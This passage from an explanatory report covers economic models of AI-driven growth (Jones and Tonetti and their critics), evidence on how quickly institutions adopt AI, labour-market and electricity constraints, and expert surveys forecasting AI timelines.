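$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Jones and Tonetti apply the same formula to cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer, which they take to be a third of the economy. The gains vary greatly with the elasticity:

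| Elasticity $\sigma$ | $\theta$ | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −4 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.3 | −2.33 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | −0.33 | 6% | 238% |

The 2 percent in Charles Jones's slides matches an elasticity of 0.5, so his preferred value gives an even smaller gain. In the summer he published an essay version of the talk in the Journal of Economic Perspectives. According to Conversable Economist, a blog by the journal's managing editor, Jones calculates in the essay that GDP would rise by 19 percent if AI replaced all cognitive labour and such labour made up half of all inputs. The 19 percent matches an elasticity of 0.2.

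These examples understate the gain from automation because they hold the rest of the economy fixed, so displaced workers don't move to other jobs. If programmers and their equipment did move, free software would make the economy about 4 percent richer instead of 2. The difference is larger for cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti take to be half of all paid labour. If those workers moved into the remaining human jobs, they would double the labour there, and with an elasticity of 0.3 the gain would rise from 19 to about 48 percent. Retraining accountants as electricians would take years, so the immediate gain would be closer to 19 percent, rising towards 48 as workers moved.

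Moving people and machines to the remaining work matters even more when most tasks are automated. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that all of those freed by automation move to the remaining tasks. On that assumption, output rises 100-fold if 10 percent of tasks remain and the elasticity is 0.5. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, it rises about 27-fold, compared with 2.7-fold if nothing moves. A 27-fold rise over 20 years would mean growth of about 18 percent a year, which is close to explosive, even though people would still do a tenth of the tasks. That growth would be temporary because it comes from a single wave of automation.

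### Two futures from one model

To study growth over time, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and therefore research spending. Automation also makes research cheaper, because research uses the same goods as the rest of the economy. Jones and Tonetti call this feedback loop a flywheel.

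They run the model with two sets of numbers. In the first, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business since 1950. In the second, the gap is 9.5 points across the whole economy, which is the computer industry's figure. They call this second case "Moore's Law everywhere" in the slides, after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

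The paper and the slides mark three successive dates on their charts. The table compares version 0.4 of the paper with the later slides for the baseline case, in which the share of human tasks approaches but never reaches zero. The trend is constant income growth of 2 percent.

| Result | Paper, 29 March 2026 | Slides, 1 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing the past: growth per year | 2.2%, 2.5%, 2.9% | 2.3%, 2.6%, 3.0% |
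| Continuing the past: income above trend | 3%, 13%, 35% | 4%, 15%, 38% |
| Moore's law everywhere: growth per year | 4.2%, 6.1%, 9.6% | 4.7%, 7.3%, 13.0% |
| Moore's law everywhere: income compared with trend | 1.4, 2.4 and 7.4 times | 1.5, 3.2 and 23.5 times |

In the March paper, the 13 percent gain in income is for 2060, and the growth rates of 6.1 and 9.6 percent are for 2030 and 2040. The slides probably use the same years.

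If past trends continue, AI makes little visible difference to growth for decades. In March, Jones and Tonetti also compared a version of their model in which machines eventually do every task with one in which people always keep 3 percent of tasks. The results were almost identical for 75 years. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of their February talk, reports that full automation led to infinite income only after about two centuries.

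If Moore's law applied throughout the economy, income in the March paper's model would become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always needed people. The real economy would hit some other limit first, but the model still implies explosive growth within a working lifetime, even though people usually cite it as evidence against such growth.

Even the slow version is close to the edge. Jones and Tonetti sum up the strength of the flywheel in a number, $\Phi$. If it is below 1, growth per person eventually settles at

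$$g = \frac{\Phi n}{1-\Phi}$$

where $n$ is population growth, set at 1 percent a year. If $\Phi$ is above 1, growth explodes. It is 0.95 when the past continues and 2.06 with Moore's law everywhere. At 0.95 the formula gives long-run growth of 19 percent a year, although the economy takes a very long time to get there. At 0.90 it would give 9 percent. The model is therefore better evidence that acceleration could be slow than about where growth ends up.

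### Acemoglu's estimate and the replies

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the lowest well-known estimate, calculating in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices the same year and estimated 0.7 points. Over ten years, AI would raise productivity by less than 1 percent by Acemoglu's estimate and about 7 percent by theirs.

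Both estimates are now mainly of historical interest, because AI agents in 2024 could rarely complete even an hour of skilled work alone. Their method still works with updated numbers. It adds up the cost savings from AI task by task, so the result depends on which tasks AI can do, how widely businesses use it and how much it saves.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, do this for the years to 2030. The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September, and Charles Jones is one of its authors. In the middle scenario, AI affects 30 percent of human tasks, businesses use it in 40 percent of those cases, and each use cuts the cost by 0.45 in logarithms, or about 36 percent. Labour receives 60 percent of income, so productivity rises by about

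$$0.6 \times 0.30 \times 0.40 \times 0.45 \approx 0.03$$

or 3 percent. GDP rises by more than that because businesses also invest in more machines:

| Scenario | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Modest change | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial change | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme change | 32% higher |

The modest scenario is only slightly above Acemoglu's 2025 estimate. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15 percent a year. Korinek and colleagues present the scenarios for comparison and don't assign probabilities to them.

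The extreme scenario's result differs from Jones and Tonetti's calculation that even unlimited cognitive work would add only about 19 percent, because the later paper makes different assumptions. It uses an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.3, lets displaced workers find other jobs and allows for new investment. It also takes the pace of automation as given. Faster research adds almost nothing by 2030, when the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues think their model probably understates this effect, because it leaves out some of the ways that research and automation reinforce each other.

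Automating cognitive work alone could not sustain growth of 15 percent, because AI would run out of such work to take over. The paper stops at 2030 mainly because it leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

### What critics say the model leaves out

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) responded to Jones and Tonetti's January draft, in which output was 4 percent above trend by 2040 and 19 percent above it by 2060. Coey accepts their model as an account of past automation but thinks it contains little that is specific to AI.

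One of his complaints is that the model assumes new ideas improve machines at every task in a fixed pattern. Real inventors can choose which tasks to work on, and as other work gets cheaper they have more reason to choose the bottlenecks. If care workers were the last scarce input in a rich economy, a machine that could do their job would be extremely valuable. The objection is a good one, but past inventors had the same incentive, and Jones and Tonetti fit the model to what those inventors achieved. For the objection to change the model's results, AI would have to make bottlenecks easier to work on as well as more profitable.

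Coey also wants the model to include digital workers, whose number would grow with investment in AI. Jones and Tonetti could reply that a digital worker is a kind of machine, and that their model already lets machines replace people completely within a task. Adding digital workers matters only if they are general. An improved AI model, unlike an improved combine harvester, may be better at bookkeeping, law and engineering at once. The remaining human tasks could then disappear much faster than the historical rate of 2 percent a year that Jones and Tonetti use.

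The model also has only one kind of idea, so it can't represent AI that speeds up AI research in particular. Coey adds that AI might change how research works by helping scientists combine earlier results. This could matter a great deal because the slow version is so close to the threshold for explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti set the number that describes how past ideas affect new ones at −2, which means that ideas get harder to find quite quickly. Changing only that number, to −1, would raise $\Phi$ from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode. Coey admits that he has only anecdotes to suggest that AI is having this effect.

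Some bottlenecks may not depend on people. Conversable Economist points out that AI won't create more land or natural resources. Jones and Tonetti's model has no fixed supply of land, so it is too optimistic on this point. Conversable Economist also notes that organisations and politics may be slow to adapt.

### Robots and the last human tasks

The results depend most on how soon machines can do the tasks that still need people, many of them physical. With the same elasticity of 0.3, the March paper gives either barely noticeable acceleration for decades or infinite income before 2060, depending on how fast machines improve. The elasticity determines how much the remaining human tasks hold back the economy, so it hardly matters once machines can do everything.

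Peter McCluskey makes this argument on his blog, Bayesian Investor. In July he responded to a later draft of the paper, which had lowered the elasticity to 0.2. A lower elasticity should slow growth, but projected growth in 2040, assuming Moore's law everywhere, had risen from 9.6 to 13 percent, so changes to other inputs must have outweighed the lower elasticity. McCluskey expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. He attributes nearly all of the difference to robots, which he thinks will match a typical worker at general labour around the end of this decade. He reads the slow version of the model as putting this in the 2040s or later.

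He also objects that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, before AI could have much effect on them. He is right that such data can't show whether AI has broken the old pattern. But newer data would show this only if businesses had already automated work on a large scale, so the lack of newer data doesn't support his forecast either.

McCluskey's evidence about robots is much weaker than the evidence about software. He extends METR's trend in time horizons to physical work, although METR measures mostly software tasks, and he cites research in which better software made up for clumsy hardware. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that will need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. A robot that can fold shirts in a laboratory is far from being able to do either. McCluskey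 predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever of these tasks are needed for growth, though he allows that dementia care may not be one of them.

That exception is important because every task in Jones and Tonetti's model is essential, so a small amount of human care work could eventually hold back everything else. In a real economy, people could keep paying human carers while machines made far more of everything else. Measured output would still grow quickly, but only if people wanted much more of those other goods. If they preferred to spend their extra income on human care, teaching and live sport, a growing share of the economy would go to work that hardly gets more productive.

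The cost of the robots would probably not be the main obstacle. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, one $100,000 robot for each of America's 165 million workers would cost $16.5 trillion, about a quarter of the value of the country's existing capital. Even if a capable design existed tomorrow, manufacturers would need time to build the factories, motors and batteries. McCluskey expects weak links to limit growth after 2030, but he thinks they will mostly be things like energy supply rather than human labour.

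## Observed effects: what institutions and the economy have done with AI so far

Every economic model of AI has to assume how quickly businesses will hand work over to AI. Four years after the release of ChatGPT, we have enough evidence to check those assumptions. Individuals adopted AI very quickly, organisations have been much slower, and AI has so far had no clear effect on national output or total employment. Some people think all powerful technologies spread this way and expect the full effect to take decades. Others think adoption has started slowly because the tools still need a human operator, and that more capable AI will itself remove many of the obstacles to adoption.

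### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that AI's effects will take decades in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They divide the path from discovery to effect into four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product. Adoption is one person's or company's decision to use it, and diffusion is the spread of that use through a society, which can require new company structures, habits and laws. The speed of each stage is limited separately, so doubling the pace of invention does little to speed up diffusion if, for example, hospitals need years to reorganise their wards.

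Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" but compare it with electricity, and Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, puts it on the scale of the industrial revolution. He and Amodei agree about the size of the change but disagree about whether it will take decades or years. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, complain that predictions like the compressed century often ignore the organisations and regulators that can slow or limit a capability's effects. This is a little unfair to Amodei, whose own list of limits includes laws, habits and fears, though he expects intelligence to get around them much sooner.

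Test results can't easily refute this argument, because it doesn't depend on AI staying weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that neither a new breakthrough nor a disappointing model should change anyone's mind about their view. The limits they describe lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. But they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

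They expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to inform decisions about them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods are harder to check, as the hospital-software company Epic found with a tool for predicting sepsis. It looked accurate in internal tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tool had partly learned to detect diagnoses that doctors had already made, which didn't help them find new cases.

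Danger also slows down learning. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself and surpassed every human within hours. Self-driving cars also learned from experience, but this took more than twenty years because developers could only try each version on slightly harder roads than the last. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, replies that a teenager learns to drive in months. On this view, the delay came from AI that needed too much data, and it could shrink as AI improves. But even if a car learned to drive in a week, a regulator would need an enormous number of miles to find out whether it was safer than a person, because fatal crashes happen only about once in every 100 million miles of American driving.

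### Electric motors and computers

The main historical support comes from electricity. According to the economic historian Paul David, whose work Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, electric motors were widely used but had no visible effect on productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882. Factories were built around a single steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, and owners who just replaced it with a big electric motor gained little. The gains came when companies redesigned whole buildings around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and supervised people. Each industry had to experiment to find out what worked.

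Computers followed a similar course. The economist Robert Solow said in 1987 that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth didn't pick up until the mid-1990s.

The comparison with electric motors gets weaker as AI gets closer to Amodei's definition. People can use chatbots on phones and computers they already own, without rebuilding a factory, and AI can suggest better ways to lay out a workplace, which a motor can't. The AI Futures Project argues that AI is so general, and in some ways so like a person, that fitting it into an office is almost trivial, much as a lawyer starts consulting a new paralegal. A system that could do everything a remote worker does would take little more effort to adopt than a new employee. Today's systems can't do that yet. Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects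 of staff. Slow adoption of current AI is therefore only weak evidence that powerful AI would spread slowly. Even so, a company that hired a thousand brilliant people in one day would need time to work out what to do with them.

### How quickly people and companies took it up

ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* cites this as evidence that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. The major AI companies' combined annual revenue also grew more than tenfold in two years.

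Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a product can reach everyone overnight without changing how anyone works. The first 100 million users included many who were just curious, and the next 100 million took about a year. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day. But use rose dramatically once OpenAI made GPT-5 switch to reasoning automatically, so one change to the product removed a barrier that had seemed to be a matter of human habit.

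Hours of use are more informative than numbers of users. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours involved it. The study behind these figures estimated a labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which amounts to assuming that AI makes those hours 25 percent more productive.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports newer figures from a US Census Bureau survey. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18 percent of American firms used AI in at least one business function. The share was 50 to 60 percent among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. Of the firms using AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. Workers used AI for their own tasks in 23 percent of firms, so some employees apparently started using AI before their companies adopted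 it.

The two camps disagree even about what is happening now. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors used AI for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up one percentage point from the year before. A doctor who once asked a chatbot about side effects might count in the first survey but not in the second. Neither figure measures how often AI changed what happened to a patient.

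The AI Futures Project also thinks looking at average adoption is a mistake, because the most aggressive adopters determine the pace. Its scenario needs only AI companies, governments and armed forces to use AI. This is right for an intelligence explosion, since a hospital that is slow to adopt AI can't delay research at OpenAI. But the most aggressive adopters are a much worse guide to health or living standards, which depend on what ordinary hospitals and businesses do.

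Software development is the fairest test so far, because programmers are keen on AI and few regulations limit their use of it. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) divides the job into deciding, executing and delivering, and says AI mainly speeds up executing. If each stage takes a third of the time and executing comes to take no time at all, the whole job goes only 1.5 times as fast. In September, Narayanan wrote that AI now produces close to 100 percent of the code at many companies, that these companies release software moderately faster, and that the benefit to users is still unclear. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is on the high side of "moderately" but far smaller than the change in how much code AI writes.

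Narayanan predicts that even if AI could do every task in most office jobs, nothing would change abruptly. He expects people to hand AI whatever they can specify as a task and to do the essential work in between, which nobody can write down. This prediction is hard to disprove because whatever people still do can count as essential, so it needs a numerical test. If software companies cut their staff by half over a couple of years and released more than before, most of the work in between can't have been essential.

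### Where AI has outrun the next step

AI already finds software flaws faster than people repair them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026), a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, which means maintainers had fixed about 4 percent. Some reports were probably too recent for anyone to have dealt with them, but the gap is very large. A company can find a flaw with an AI agent and some computing power, but someone who understands the program then has to check that the repair breaks nothing else, and users have to install it.

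A rich company can fix far more security flaws than many maintainers of free software can. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credits language models for the volume. Microsoft has paid engineers and a system for sending updates to its customers, and many maintainers of free software lack these resources.

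Slow adoption of AI does not protect anyone from attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that someone who wants to cause harm can skip the slow process of changing an organisation. By mid-November, public records listed more than 100,000 software flaws for 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. Attackers still exploit about 1.4 percent of them, so there are about twice as many attacks to defend against.

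Academic reviewers also face a surge in submissions. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, drew about 800 submissions for each of its two previous editions, and its public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may now submit at most five papers. Submissions appear publicly under their authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Lance Fortnow reported in *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) that some theory professors want hiring committees to consider no more than three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward and to test how well the candidate understands them.

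A committee can use proof checkers like Lean to establish that a theorem is true, but not to determine whether it matters or whether anyone understands it. STOC lets reviewers use AI, which may help experts review more in the limited time they have. For now, the conference limits submissions because it can't increase experts' reading time.

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Physician oversight loosens in stages, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* in Becker's Hospital Review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Utah had already let another company's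 AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

This is much faster than the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor's theory might suggest, but it works because acne creams rarely do serious harm. If none of 500 patients suffers a serious injury, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 500, or 0.6 percent, by a standard rule of thumb. That is far too high for a drug that millions of people take. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, Utah would need about 30,000 patients with no serious injuries. A state could reach that number in a year or two if enough people used the service, so the method could also work for riskier drugs, but more slowly.

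Clinical trials of new drugs take 7.5 years on average and are harder to shorten, because some of that time is spent waiting for a disease to run its course. Kapoor and colleagues object to ending the analysis there, and want to know which parts of drug testing simulation could replace and how regulators could change their procedures. Amodei asks for much the same, so on this subject the two camps mainly disagree about how much time reform could save.

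They also agree that legislatures are slow. Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello, and warns that AI could go from a toy to a country of geniuses while Congress works on one law. Yet he wants the government to test the most advanced models before release, as it does with aircraft. Such testing would make the pace of AI deployment depend on one more institution.

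### Jobs and output

Output and unemployment look ordinary so far. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan summarised the journalist Derek Thompson's reading of the American figures, in which economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and pay were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

These figures rule out a huge effect but not a moderate one. The top of that study's range, a 0.9 percent rise in productivity over the nearly two years to August 2024, would have added about half a percentage point a year to growth. Growth varies by more than that for other reasons, so national statistics can't distinguish a gain of this size from no gain. They can also overstate AI's benefit, because building a data centre counts as output whether or not the AI it runs turns out to be useful.

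Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*, suggests that change is hard to see because AI has given most people hardly any new physical goods, and the main parts of life, such as food, transport and family, go on as before. He thinks the change is real but could take a century.

Employment data are more detailed, and three studies from 2026 point in somewhat different directions:

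| Study | Finding | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford researchers | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs is 19% below that of their peers | Other shocks to the same occupations, such as a slump in technology hiring |
| Banque de France | Permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022; no discernible fall in total headcount | Higher interest rates, which began to rise in the same year |
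| Statistics Canada | No broad evidence that AI has substantially cut hiring; youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure | A small effect of AI could be hidden in a general decline |

All three studies compare occupations in which AI can do much of the work with others in which it can do little. This removes the effect of anything that affects all jobs equally, such as a recession, but not of something that happens to hit exposed jobs harder. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, Stanford, 2026) distinguishes an employment gap from widespread displacement in its title. A gap of 19 percent doesn't mean that AI has eliminated 19 percent of these jobs, because part of a gap can come from growth in the less exposed jobs.

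*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) suggests what an early effect of AI on employment would look like. Stable headcounts are poor evidence that AI is having no effect, because companies find it easier not to hire than to dismiss people. If a tenth of a company's staff leave each year and it replaces only four out of five, its headcount falls by just 2 percent a year, but a graduate looking for work there finds a fifth fewer openings.

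The Canadian study, which Head Topics covered in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026), is the best reason for caution. If employers also hired fewer young people for jobs where AI can do little of the work, something other than AI was reducing youth hiring, at least in Canada. Together, the studies make it plausible that AI is closing some entry-level jobs to young people, but they don't support the idea that it has already caused mass unemployment.

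Companies' own explanations don't establish whether AI caused their layoffs. When the payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs in February 2026, its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI had enabled a new way of working. Narayanan and Kapoor think this was probably "AI washing", in which a company blames AI for cuts it would have made anyway. In March 2025, New York added a checkbox about AI to the notices that companies must file before mass layoffs. It was the first American state to do so, according to the passage from their essay that Willison (2026) quotes. The checkbox is a useful idea, but it relies on employers to be honest, and a company may prefer to sound innovative to investors or blameless to the public.

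All of this evidence also lags behind the technology. METR measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete half the time. This time horizon was about one hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026. Most of the hiring decisions in these studies came before AI could complete day-long tasks half the time.

### Electricity, grid connections and chips

Organisations could in principle change their decisions quickly, but connecting a power station takes time. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the world's data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI accounting for about three quarters of the increase. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according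 to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026).

On those figures, AI would get roughly 386 extra terawatt-hours a year. OpenAI's Abilene site would use about 7.2 terawatt-hours if it ran at 824 megawatts all year, so the increase could power more than 50 sites of that size. The central estimate for short tasks at ten times human speed is 12 million copies per site, which gives over 600 million copies without any improvement in chips. Electricity is therefore no obstacle to running millions of copies.

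Electricity supply is a serious obstacle to sustaining the current growth in the world's capacity to run AI models. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity is growing 3.4-fold a year, which would multiply it by about 450 in five years, while the IEA expects data centres' total electricity use only to double. AI will use a larger share of that electricity, and chips and software will keep getting more efficient, but efficiency would have to improve enormously to make up the difference.

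According to the IEA, projects are waiting for grid connections, and manufacturers are short of memory, power equipment and capacity for chip packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory. Planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, so companies won't build them all. Better AI might speed up design and planning, but a factory for electrical equipment still takes time to build. The IEA's figure is a projection based on current policies, which governments can change, not an upper limit.

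### Which limits are giving way

So far, limits have eased mostly where a computer can check the answer or a mistake does little harm. Lean can check a proof without a referee, and Utah could relax its supervision of acne prescriptions after only a few hundred patients. The hardest limits to ease are waits for a slow disease to progress, rare side effects to appear or a power grid to expand. Expert attention and company organisation are somewhere in between, since AI can help with both, but only if people decide to let it.

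Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction has held so far, but narrowly. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a statistical tie between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals' lead has fallen from 20 points per question in spring 2025 to 0.26.

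The second prediction looks shakier. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that giving to charity is a poor test, because people often do it willingly. Given that caveat, the study does not strictly contradict their prediction, but it is hard to reconcile with their belief that people are already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve.

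Both predictions are about AI's abilities, so they can't settle how fast it spreads. The slow economic effects to date can't settle it either, because both camps expected them. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) reports that the AI 2027 team expects progress to accelerate rapidly around the time AI automates AI research, which hasn't happened yet. Kapoor and colleagues plan regular tests of whether agents can do open-ended research. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

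The camps do expect different things from the next few years, if AI keeps improving:

| What to watch | If people and organisations set the pace | If AI clears its own obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Repairs keep falling behind discoveries | AI writes and tests repairs, and the backlog shrinks |
| Software companies where AI writes nearly all the code | Moderate gains and roughly stable staff | Output per person multiplies while teams shrink |
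| Permission for AI to prescribe | Stays with low-risk treatments for years | Spreads to riskier drugs as soon as the safety data allow |
| New drugs for slow diseases | Trials take about as long as now | Regulators accept earlier signs of benefit, and trials shorten |
| National productivity | Growth stays near its long-run rate | Growth rises well above it for several years |

Evidence on the flaws and the software companies will come first, since neither depends on a regulator. Evidence on productivity will take longest, but a large effect would be easy to see. The 2024 study assumed that AI would make some work hours a quarter more productive. If that gain applied to a fifth of all work hours, a much larger share than the study assumed, output per hour would rise by 5 percent. Spread over three years, that would add about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth, compared with normal growth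 in income per person of about 2 percent a year.

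## Forecasts by experts, forecasters and company leaders

Forecasts of when AI will surpass people at nearly everything range from 2027 to after 2100. Some of that range reflects real disagreement, but the wording of the question also has a large effect. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave dates almost 70 years apart for two events that sound nearly the same. Since early 2025, AI's abilities have mostly grown faster than forecasters expected, but several famous predictions about its effect on jobs did not come true by their stated dates.

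### What AI researchers expected

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The survey, which they ran in autumn 2023, was the third in a series that began in 2016. Their questions were about feasibility, not adoption. They asked some respondents about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, the standard used in the first survey, and asked others about machines that could do the same for every occupation.

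| Event | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the date forecast for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Yet in all three surveys it was more than sixty years later. In the first, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 researchers put full automation of labour 122 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts differ. They had first asked the occupation group about truck drivers, surgeons and other specific workers, which may have made full automation seem more remote. Some people may also have forecast when machines would be adopted, rather than when they would be able to do the work, despite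 the instructions.

The forecasts also depended on the form in which respondents gave them. Half the respondents named the years by which they thought an event would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of happening. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within, for example, 10, 20 and 50 years. For "every task", the 50 percent date was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second. The headline date of 2047 combines the two groups' forecasts with equal weight, so neither group gave that date.

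Grace and colleagues got a single date by fitting a curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement calls. If one researcher is certain the date is 2030 and another is certain it is 2100, their average curve stays at 50 percent for the seventy years in between, although neither thinks the odds are even.

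The questions about single tasks are easier to check. Researchers expected AI to need 17 years to wire a new house, 22 to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, and 27 to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven questions with a million-dollar reward). AI solved such a problem within three years, while robot electricians are still a long way off. The researchers therefore got the order wrong as well as the speed. When Grace and colleagues asked which existing job would be among the last to be automated, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics. Making all the survey's dates earlier by the same amount would not correct them, because the dates for physical work may be about right or even too early.

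A successor survey in December 2024 produced no better forecasts on mathematics. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for solving a problem of that kind, slightly later than the date given a year earlier. The researchers know how models work, but they qualified for the survey by publishing papers, which doesn't require skill at forecasting.

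### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people new questions every month, so it can track how their views change. The panel includes superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), computer scientists and industry professionals made up 120 of the 277 experts. The rest were economists and staff of policy think tanks.

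In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about AGI, using a question worded much more carefully than most. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' median date is 2047.

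People often leave out the "if". Someone who held the median views would give AGI a 40 percent chance by 2050 and would not reach 50 percent until around 2057. That is surprisingly late for a standard well below Amodei's. The word "every" may partly explain the late date, because a single occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay the event.

The panel also judges when the event has happened, which avoids a dispute over tests but can make the forecasts easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first presented 23 percent as the experts' probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the question asked what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description. A forecaster who is sure progress will be moderate, but expects 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 23 percent while thinking rapid progress almost impossible.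 The institute corrected its report after readers noticed the error.

Another LEAP question is more directly relevant to whether AI could rival the industrial revolution. It uses a ten-level scale by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Experts on average give AI a 35 percent chance of reaching level 8 by 2040 and another 35 percent chance of going higher. That second figure is hard to reconcile with their AGI dates, which imply only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. Some of the gap may come from comparing an average with a median. Any remaining gap would mean that the experts either think AI could have an effect as large as agriculture's without meeting the AGI definition, or haven't checked whether their answers are consistent.

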